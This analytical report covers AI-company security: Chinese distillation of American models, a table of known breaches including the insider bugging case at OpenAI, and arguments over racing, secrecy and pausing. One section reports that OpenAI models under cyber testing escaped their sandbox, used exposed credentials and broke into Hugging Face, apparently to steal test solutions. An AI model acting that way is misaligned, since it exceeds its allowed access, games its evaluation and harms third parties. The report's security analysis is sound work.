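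The word "theft" is more awkward because the American companies trained their own models on text from the internet, sometimes possibly in breach of websites' terms, and authors and publishers are suing over it. When Anthropic published its February accusation, Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, replied that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security answered that the Chinese companies had used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that people who believe American companies have infringed their copyright can sue them in American courts.

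These differences are real, but they count as much against the word "theft" as for it. If training on other people's text without permission is not automatically theft, neither is training on Claude's text. The difference between the cases is the deception, and "fraud" describes that more accurately.

### Is it the state?

The agencies wrote in September that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They claimed only that the government probably knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them. "State-adjacent" is even vaguer, because it could describe a company that takes orders from a ministry or one that merely sells it software.

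Press coverage often dropped these limits. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) opened with the claim about government awareness, but its headline named China itself as the thief. In April the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models, but Kratsios had described proxy accounts and jailbreaking (using prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). He encouraged the stronger reading himself by writing on X that the campaigns were meant "to steal American AI", as MeriTalk reported.

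Reuters came closest to testing the claim that the Chinese state directs the copying. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, according to The Straits Times, which carried the investigation. They found government documents that encouraged distillation in general, including a January policy on AI in manufacturing from eight agencies, but none that told companies to distil American models. Chinese developers had also asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ended and organised collection began, which suggests that the government had not ordered the collection.

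The companies' behaviour also looks commercial, since a developer has an obvious business reason to switch to a rival's newest model within a day or pass off a rival's answers as its own. However, Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Chinese law requires companies to censor their products, so this is evidence that the state shapes what they build, but not that it planned the copying.

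Much of the argument for state involvement relies on military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Just Security cites research that found dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and a study of nearly 3,000 military contracts related to AI. It also quotes American officials who said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations.

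This evidence makes it likely that the Chinese military will use whatever good models Chinese companies produce. It shows that some of the companies have ties to the state, but not that the state directed their distillation. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and build on them, so a contract for a system that uses them does not prove that DeepSeek was the seller. American AI companies also sell to the Pentagon, and those sales do not show that the Pentagon chooses their training data. Evidence of state direction would be an order, a payment for the work, or a state body that collected the results.

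### If both words are too strong

The security concern does not depend on whether the copying is theft or whether a state is behind it. Chinese companies can copy useful abilities from American models for purely commercial reasons, and the military can then buy or download the improved models. Anthropic argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using them for cyber attacks or biological weapons. Its later report contains an example with obvious military relevance. According to Infobae, Anthropic said Zhipu (the Chinese name of Z.AI) first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Fable, which was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, and turned to an older model when Fable's defences proved too strong.

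The US government can also act on this concern without proving theft or state direction. Officials can put a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it, if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. The Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. If it knew from late 2024 and let them continue, it bears some responsibility even if it never ordered them. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

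This argument is weakest on how much China gains from distillation. If distillation adds only a little to what Chinese companies could do anyway, it also adds little to what the Chinese military can do. Hackers who probably had state backing have already used Claude itself through ordinary accounts, so a distilled copy is not their only way to use its capabilities.

Critics of the wording object to the measures that follow from it. Just Security proposes going well beyond closed accounts and lawsuits, starting with the Entity List, then limits on cloud computing and, if the companies do not change, sanctions that block all their dealings with Americans. The three agencies recommended that AI companies secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and would have no way of knowing.

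Calling distillation theft can also make the case for other security measures look stronger than it is. A data centre built to SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, would not stop distillation, because customers would still be able to query the model. Closer checks on accounts, limits on unusual traffic and better protection of hidden reasoning would help more. Toner warned that focusing too narrowly on distillation could distract from intrusions and insiders. Confusing distillation with theft can also lead employers to suspect their Chinese-born staff, although the public accusations are about outsiders using accounts and give no new reason for that suspicion.

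## Who has actually breached AI companies

In the known breaches of AI companies, insiders and hackers with no proven government ties far outnumber state spies. This is some evidence that companies and officials are watching the wrong attackers, but the record is short, most of the suspects are unidentified or unconvicted, and breaches that went unnoticed or weren't made public are missing from it.

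### The known breaches

The table below lists incidents that meet three conditions:

- Someone entered a system or room without permission, or misused access that an employer had given them.
- The victim develops AI models or supplies a company that does. For large technology companies, the material also had to concern AI or processors.
- The victim, a prosecutor or a court filing has described the incident.

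The list is not complete, but it includes the cases that people cite most often.

| Date | Victim | Attacker | Way in | What they obtained | Certainty about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Nvidia | Lapsus$, a criminal group | Unclear | Staff passwords and confidential files | High: a London jury found two teenagers responsible |
| 2022–23 | Google | Insider: Linwei Ding | His own access | 1,255 documents on chips and data centres | High: a jury convicted him of theft, but the espionage convictions fell |
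| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Unidentified hacker | Unknown | Staff discussions of AI technology on an internal forum | Low: OpenAI believed it was a private individual |
| 2024 | Hugging Face | Unidentified hacker | Unknown | Possibly access keys that users had stored | None |
| 2025 | xAI | Insider: a former engineer | His own access | Confidential files, allegedly | Medium: xAI's claim in a civil suit |
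| November 2025 | Mixpanel, a supplier to OpenAI | Unidentified hacker | Phishing by text message | Names, email addresses and rough locations of OpenAI's business users | Low |
| Charged 2026 | Google and others | Insiders: three engineers | Their own access, allegedly | Trade secrets, some of which allegedly went to Iran | Medium: an indictment |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's own AI models | A software flaw and exposed passwords or keys | Access to internal systems | Very high: OpenAI admitted it |
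| September 2026 | OpenAI | Insider: Abdulrahman Alfozan, allegedly | A hidden recorder | Recordings of meetings | Medium: he has pleaded not guilty |

The engineers charged in 2026 were Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Their indictment and xAI's lawsuit are only accusations.

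Leaks and misconfigurations are not in the table because nobody had to break in. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked after Meta gave them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older Mistral model. Companies also expose data by mistake. The security company Wiz found 38 terabytes of private data that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally made public, and later found a DeepSeek database of users' chats that anyone could read.

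Failed phishing attempts, distillation and physical attacks are also missing. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a man who allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at an AI chief executive's home in April 2026. AI companies have to guard against such violence, but it is not a way of stealing models.

The table includes breaches of large technology companies only if they had a known connection with AI. This favours the critics, because it leaves out cases where state hackers got into the networks of companies that run some of the largest AI programmes. Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen intellectual property from it, and Microsoft said in January 2024 that Russian intelligence had been reading its executives' email.

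The known attackers' motives often had little to do with national strategy. Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. The engineer xAI sued had accepted a job at OpenAI, an American rival.

The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum had no known link to China, yet it became part of the argument about China. *The New York Times* revealed it in July 2024 under the headline "A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too". The inference is reasonable, since a company that cannot keep out one person would struggle to keep out an intelligence agency. But the breach is evidence only of OpenAI's weakness at the time, not of what China was doing.

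### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020 and was applying for citizenship. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a small recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

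OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The criminal complaint states that the camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television on 5 October. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in an unattended bag that also contained his wallet and identification. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that investigators found a chatbot account associated with his wife that contained questions about building and hiding recorders. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

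OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said its maker had designed it to evade detection. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reported that the company also said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) identified the device as a cheap, thumb-sized hobbyist circuit board from a Chinese manufacturer. The manufacturer is the only known connection with China. The equipment was within an amateur's budget on RAND's scale, but planting it was much easier for someone who already worked in the building.

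Prosecutors charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Officials made the case sound much more serious. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said it showed why "winning the global super intelligence race" was a matter of national security. The connection is unclear, because leading in AI gives others more reason to bug a country's companies. Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, objected that his client's birthplace seemed to have attracted the most attention. He told The National that prosecutors had not accused Alfozan of stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent.

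Later filings gave more reason to suspect a Saudi connection. A member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project, writing in one message that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", a common way of agreeing. He had also bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors left open whether he had wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

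Alfozan's wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for. His lawyers said the official was her brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relayed the *Wall Street Journal*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail and promised not to issue him travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he thought Alfozan might flee.

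A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) noted that the charge was still interception, not economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Judge Vince Chhabria, who had overturned Ding's espionage convictions, then questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless prosecutors disclosed evidence of something more serious.

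On 23 November prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. Dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI in September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". He had apparently sorted the files by date, named them by subject, made AI transcripts of some and uploaded at least a few to Dropbox. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that his phone also contained a photograph of a confidential document about OpenAI's partnership with another company.

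Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that there were more than 160 hours of recordings and that at least one captured a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors said Alfozan had repeatedly used an OpenAI tool to search for details of the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He had also been in touch with the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. Not all of this contact was secret, as the minister had attended a round table that Alfozan, OpenAI's only Saudi employee, hosted in San Francisco.

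His lawyers said he had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and described him as an over-curious tinkerer. Curiosity might explain why he built a recorder, but if the prosecutors' account of the files is accurate, it is a poor explanation for a labelled archive of other people's meetings. Even then, the files would not show whom the archive was for.

Shortly before the next bail hearing, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or an agent of another country. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material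 on Alfozan's computer. This is in tension with the earlier concession but does not contradict it, because Alfozan could have had the material without stealing it. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* gives the trial date as 20 January, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Saudi officials have used insiders at an American technology company before. In 2014 and 2015, two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked up private details of the Saudi government's critics. Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged With Helping Saudis Spy on Critics* reports that Abouammo received $300,000 and a watch worth at least $20,000. A jury convicted him in 2022. Alzabarah left the country before prosecutors could charge him, which is partly why they worried about Alfozan.

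The Twitter case weakens the argument that companies should worry about insiders instead of states, because a government can pay an employee for access that its hackers lack. It also weakens the argument for preparing mainly for China.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody would have predicted this from a threat model based on foreign governments. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and ran them in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full abilities. The models got around the isolation and also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI said that their actions were unintended and resulted from their attempts to solve the test.

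OpenAI models were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They had got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and used credentials that other people had left exposed. Hugging Face concluded that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions.

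This intrusion was serious, but no spy, criminal or disgruntled employee was behind it. RAND classifies attackers by their people, money and time, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target or budgeted for an attack. A company that considers only which governments want its secrets could easily overlook the systems it is testing. Some familiar remedies still apply, though, because any intruder can use exposed passwords.

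### What the counts miss

Four of the nine cases in the table involve insiders, three involve unidentified hackers, one involves a criminal group and one involves AI models. None is a proven state operation. Some kinds of attackers are more likely than others to end up in such a table, so these counts don't show that states are a minor problem.

Criminals often announce their thefts because they want a ransom or attention. Insiders leave records on their employer's systems, and a lawsuit or prosecution makes the case public. An intelligence agency wants nobody to know, and if the victim's government finds out, it may keep quiet to protect its sources.

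Victims also choose what to disclose. American states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have lost, but a company that loses research often has no similar duty. This helps explain why OpenAI disclosed the Mixpanel breach within weeks, although it exposed little of technical value, while the public learned about the hacked forum from journalists more than a year later. OpenAI had told its staff and board about the forum hack but not the FBI, because its executives reasoned that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government.

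A simple correction divides the number of disclosed cases by their visibility, meaning the share of all cases that become public. If *D* is the number disclosed and *v* is the visibility, the estimated true number is

*N* = *D*/*v*.

Suppose the public knows of 12 breaches by criminals and one by a state. If 60% of criminal breaches become public, the true number is about 12/0.6 = 20. If only 5% of state breaches become public, the true number is about 1/0.05 = 20. The public record could therefore show 12 times as many criminal breaches as state breaches even if the true numbers were equal.

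One objection is that the 5% visibility rate is made up. At 1%, the same single case would imply 100 state breaches, and at 0.1% it would imply 1,000. Anyone who can choose the rate can justify any level of threat, and can explain a continued lack of evidence by choosing a lower rate.

| Share of state breaches that become public | True number implied by one known case | Chance of hearing of none if there were 20 |
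|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 82% |
| 5% | 20 | 36% |
| 20% | 5 | 1% |
| 60% | About 2 | Almost nil |

The last column, which assumes that each breach has the same independent chance of coming to light, matters more for AI because there are no confirmed state thefts from frontier AI companies. Dividing zero by any visibility rate gives zero, so the correction cannot produce an estimate. If states had succeeded 20 times, there would be roughly a one in three chance of hearing nothing at 5% visibility. At 20% visibility, silence would be good evidence that they had not succeeded that often. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the visibility rate, which nobody outside the intelligence agencies can estimate well. RAND's interviewees would put it low, but they were talking about targets of every kind.

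Companies could replace some of the guesswork with measurement, for example by hiring testers to steal a dummy file and recording how often the security staff notice. If the staff catch three attempts in ten, the company's detection rate is 30% for attackers of that skill, and presumably lower for better ones.

Another way to estimate the total number of intrusions is to compare two independent lists. Suppose a company's staff find ten intrusions and a government agency finds eight, with four on both lists. The agency found 40% of the company's ten, so it probably found about 40% of all intrusions, which would put the total at about 20. Biologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate is too low if the company and the agency both miss the same skilled intruders, which is quite likely here, but others can at least check the calculation and dispute its assumptions.

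The correction for hidden cases also has to apply to everyone. Ding copied documents for about a year before he stopped of his own accord. An insider who memorises a method may leave no trace, and nobody knows how many employees have done that. Adjusting only the Chinese figure will make China look worse by comparison, whatever the truth is.

### Frequency and severity

State thefts could cause most of the damage even if they are rare. Suppose an average criminal breach costs $10 million. If criminals really strike 12 times as often as states, an average state theft would have to cost more than $120 million for states to cause the larger total loss. If both actually strike equally often, it would only have to cost more than $10 million.

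The known cases don't show which of these is closer to the truth. Email addresses from Mixpanel are worth far less than a frontier model's weights, but nobody has yet had to value stolen weights. If a thief used the model for cyber attacks, for instance, most of the damage could fall on people outside the company. A company that considers only its own losses could therefore spend too little on defence against capable states, which is a good argument for government warnings.

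The severity of a breach depends on what the thief takes and what happens to it afterwards, and only partly on who the thief is. If a criminal gang stole a frontier model's weights and posted them online, every intelligence agency in the world, including China's, could download a copy. The gang could instead sell them to a single buyer. A company that wants to keep its weights from China therefore has to keep them from criminals too.

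### Which defences work against everyone

Misdirection does little harm if the same defences work against every likely attacker. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Defence | Against insiders | Against criminals | Against state hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and alarms on bulk copying | Strong | Strong | Useful |
| Requiring two people to approve access to weights | Strong | Strong | Useful |
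| Login keys that reject fake websites | Weak | Strong | Useful |
| Fixing known flaws and removing exposed passwords | Weak | Strong | Useful |
| Checking meeting rooms for devices | Strong | Rarely needed | Useful if they recruit staff |
| Vetting staff for foreign ties | Useful only for those with such ties | Irrelevant | Useful if they recruit staff |
| Shielded data centres and inspection of hardware | Weak | More than needed | Strong |

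The first four measures are worth having against almost any attacker. Limits on copying might have stopped both Ding and the engineer whom xAI sued. A login key tied to the genuine web address would have defeated the fake Microsoft page that the TA419 hackers used on AI policy experts, just as it defeats ordinary criminals. Installing patches quickly would not have stopped OpenAI's models from using an unknown flaw, but they would have had less to use if fewer passwords had been exposed.

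This overlap limits how much security spending a mistaken focus on China can misdirect. If a company had $100 million for security and would spend $70 million of it on shared defences whatever it believed about China, the focus could misdirect at most $30 million. This limit holds only if the company actually funds the shared defences first. Frontier AI companies generally do not publish breakdowns of their security budgets, so neither critics nor the companies' defenders can show whether fear of China has crowded out basic protection.

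The choice of attacker model matters mainly for expensive measures. Criminals rarely intercept the faint signals that computers emit or tamper with chips before delivery, so a company would pay to prevent these attacks mainly because it feared a capable state. Such spending can still pass the cost threshold for a worthwhile defence, but justifying it requires better evidence about states than justifying an alarm on bulk copying does. Meanwhile, the known breaches have exposed gaps that are cheaper to close. A recorder in a meeting room picks up research plans however well the company has isolated its servers, and Antena 3 reported that a routine check found the one at OpenAI.

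Vetting is the security measure that depends most on who a company expects to attack it. Checks for foreign ties do nothing about an employee who takes files to an American competitor, and checks for Chinese ties alone would also miss anyone working for another government. OpenAI could have required all employees, whatever their nationality, to report contact with any foreign government. Unlike a rule limited to China, that would have covered Alfozan's messages with a Saudi minister.

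## Does the risk of theft support racing, secrecy or slowing down?

People who accept the warnings that Chinese intelligence could steal a frontier company's best model or most valuable methods still disagree about how to respond. Some want the United States to develop AI faster, some want its companies to keep more secrets, and some think the companies should slow down until they can protect what they build.

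### The premises of the race argument

Most of the race argument appears in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). With a last step that politicians usually add, it runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete by building more data centres and power stations than the United States, and by stealing American methods.
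3. A Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one, because AI police and soldiers could keep a dictator in power indefinitely.
4. A long American lead would make the technology safer, because the leader could spend part of it on safety work.
5. No treaty would reliably restrain both countries.
6. Developing AI faster is the best way to keep the lead.

Aschenbrenner emphasized security more than speed, and wrote that securing the AI companies mattered most. American officials have put more weight on speed. In 2026, President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). According to NDTV, he has also argued that slowing down would hand victory to Beijing. Neither statement includes Aschenbrenner's point about using the lead to work on safety.

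Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept several of these premises but reject the conclusion. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and they think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. But they expect that China would sabotage an American bid for a monopoly before it succeeded, by hacking or, at worst, by bombing data centres. They expect the United States would do the same to China, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also reject lifting every restriction on developers to keep China from winning, calling that policy neither credible nor coherent.

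Anthropic, an AI company, argues in *2028* (2026) that democracies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI by 2028, mainly through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption. It does not ask for fewer safety rules.

### Objections to the premises

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model of a decisive advantage. The American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, which he attributes to technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a comparable advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects nuclear powers to find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the United States probably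 couldn't keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it didn't keep one on the atomic bomb. These doubts are most persuasive when the lead is only a few months, because factories would still have to turn new designs into weapons.

Anthropic, which wants an American lead, objects that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line. A Lawfare article that opposes racing makes the same objection. Without a finish line, being ahead is still useful, but reaching a capability a month earlier is seldom decisive.

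China's ability to compete depends partly on how much it can build. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China might outbuild the United States, because in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States has in total. Anthropic cites a more recent estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, China's chances depend more on theft, distillation and access to foreign chips than Aschenbrenner expected.

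The answer also depends on whether China intends to race. In 2018 *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separated the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. It warned that such talk could make each side more fearful and so help to start a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes *Situational Awareness* for helping to create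 the dangerous world it claims to describe.

Aschenbrenner partly anticipated this objection. He accepted that the Chinese Communist Party probably did not yet understand how important the technology would be, but expected that it would within a few years. Nobody can refute that prediction in advance, and it is a reason to prepare for a race, but it does not show that one has begun. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also concede that China may start racing if it comes to believe the American story.

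The premise that a Chinese victory would be worse is easier to defend. Anthropic points to the facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications that China's security agencies already use in Xinjiang. Rendall and colleagues reply that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States too. That danger is real, though elections and courts may reduce it. Their more serious objection is that the premise leaves out the possibility that neither government can control what it has built, in which case it would hardly matter which country built it.

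Almost everyone agrees that a close race is dangerous. Aschenbrenner imagines the leader delaying for six months at a critical stage to make sure its systems are safe, which it could do without falling behind if its lead were two years but not if it were two months. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. People disagree about whether American acceleration would widen the gap or provoke China to accelerate too. A lead also improves safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

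Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful, because either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, but they think the threat of sabotage could persuade governments to accept inspections. Rendall and colleagues also regard verification as a central problem. These difficulties are a strong objection to a complete halt, but a weaker one to modest agreements, such as one to exchange information about accidents, which a country would gain little by breaking.

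The last premise, that speed preserves the lead, often appears as an argument against regulation. According to Lawfare, advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that the country was in an "arms race with China". Such statements don't distinguish between rules, so basing a policy on them requires an estimate of how much a given rule would shorten the lead. Publishing a safety test might take a company a few days, while a long licensing process might take months.

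### What a lead is worth if someone can steal it

The premise that China can steal American methods weakens the premise that speed preserves the lead. Suppose that an American company is *L* months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, and that there is a probability *s* that the rival steals everything the lead depends on. If a successful theft reduces the lead to zero, the expected lead is

*L*(1 − *s*).

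The figures below are hypothetical.

| Situation | Lead | Chance of total theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 months | 50% | 3 months |
| Faster development | 8 months | 50% | 4 months |
| Better security | 6 months | 10% | 5.4 months |

In this example, security adds 2.4 months, compared with one month from speed. The company would have to extend its lead to 10.8 months to gain as much from speed alone.

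But security usually slows research. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner answers that it is clearly better to keep an advantage while working at 90% speed than to have everything "instantly stolen". That comparison assumes that theft is certain without better security. It also treats the slowdown as a one-time loss, when the loss would grow over time. If American companies worked at 90% of their former pace while Chinese companies kept their full pace, the lead would shrink by a tenth of a month every month. After two years it would have fallen from 6 months to 3.6. With a 10% chance of theft, the expected lead would then be about 3.2 months, barely more than the 3 months at the starting point, and it would drop below 3 months after about 27 months.

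This is a fair reply from people who favour speed, but it keeps the chance of theft without better security fixed at 50%. That chance would probably rise over two years, because a spy could keep trying. Aschenbrenner also expects companies to lose less time if they improve their security gradually than if the government suddenly imposes the improvements later.

At the other extreme, if theft is certain, working faster gains almost nothing. *Lock Down the Labs* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as assuming that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Andreessen opposes AI safety regulation, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay in which he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. If he were right about the downloads, the United States would be about one night ahead in research however fast its companies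 worked. It might still lead because it has more chips, but that would be a reason to build data centres quickly.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- Theft is seldom total, and what the thief gets goes out of date.
- Extra months are not all worth the same. If a lead of less than seven months were useless, an even chance of keeping eight months would be better than a 90% chance of keeping six.
- Speed can affect the chance of theft. A company in a hurry may postpone security work, but it also replaces its methods sooner, so stolen ones lose their value faster.
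- A lead can disappear without theft, through distillation, published research or employees who change jobs.
- The result is measured in months of lead, so it takes no account of whether anyone can control the AI.

Speed is therefore not always the worse investment. But anyone who cites theft as a reason to hurry needs to explain why moving faster wouldn't just give the thief a better model to steal. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, which also raises concerns about China, concludes that the American lead "hinges" on protecting breakthroughs from theft and sabotage.

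### From theft to slowing down

Some people draw the stronger conclusion that a company should delay any model that would be very dangerous if stolen until the company can protect it. They reason that companies cannot yet stop the most capable states from stealing their models, that adequate protection would take years to build, and that a thief could remove a model's safeguards.

Aschenbrenner accepts most of these premises. He warns that companies close to superintelligence but without adequate security would have to choose between pressing ahead, which would let China steal it, and waiting, which might lose them the lead. He sees this as a disaster to avoid by starting on security early. But waiting could be the better choice for someone more worried about accidents than about losing the lead.

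The evidence that companies cannot keep out a determined state is mostly expert opinion. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, even after a crash security programme by the companies alone. The post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* also judges AI companies to be a long way from state-proof security. It adds that achieving such security would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research, so some of the time gained by waiting would be lost.

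In the simple model, if a pause reduced the chance of theft from 50% to 10%, a company with a six-month lead could pause for up to about 2.7 months before its expected lead fell below the three months it would have without pausing. If Chinese companies owed half their progress to copying American models, a pause would slow them too, and the limit would double to about 5.3 months.

People who say that China advances mainly by copying should not assume that it would keep advancing as fast if American companies paused, because it would have less to copy. Helen Toner thought distillation was probably not the main reason for China's progress, which suggests that a pause would slow Chinese companies less. In either case, a six-month lead is too short to build security that takes years. A pause that long would require China to hold back as well, so whether an agreement is feasible matters more than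 people who argue for racing allow.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cite the paper for the point that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Jacob Coxon, who alleged that China had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, also fears both theft and the speed of AI development. NDTV reports that he favours stricter vetting and security like that of a nationalised industry. These measures are aimed at spies, but they would probably slow the companies too.

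Hendrycks and colleagues expect development to slow for a different reason. They think it is implausible to protect against a superpower, so they propose stopping terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders while relying on the threat of sabotage to restrain governments. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop a rival's project, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. A government might be less cautious if it were convinced that its rival was close to a decisive advantage, but a standoff that depends on such judgements is a risky way to gain time.

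### Which secrets are worth keeping

The argument for secrecy also starts from the risk of theft. According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. Every additional person is someone a spy could bribe or overhear. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that an algorithmic secret can be as short as a couple of lines of code, and that whoever has it can also plan better-informed sabotage.

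Aschenbrenner's precedent for secrecy is nuclear physics. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard urged other physicists not to publish their work on fission, over Niels Bohr's objections. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard persuaded him to keep the result secret. By the usual account, German scientists who had tested less pure graphite ruled it out and relied on scarce heavy water. The case shows that hiding a technical result can slow a rival. But the same secrecy kept the American public from debating the bomb until after the United States had used it.

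Companies hold several kinds of information, and the argument does not apply equally to all of them. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Information | Value to a thief | Value to outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high | Some, but researchers can test a model without a copy |
| Algorithmic secrets | High | Low for the public, higher for expert inspectors |
| Safety test results | Usually low, apart from details of working attacks | High |
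| Reports of incidents | Low once the company has fixed the flaw | High |
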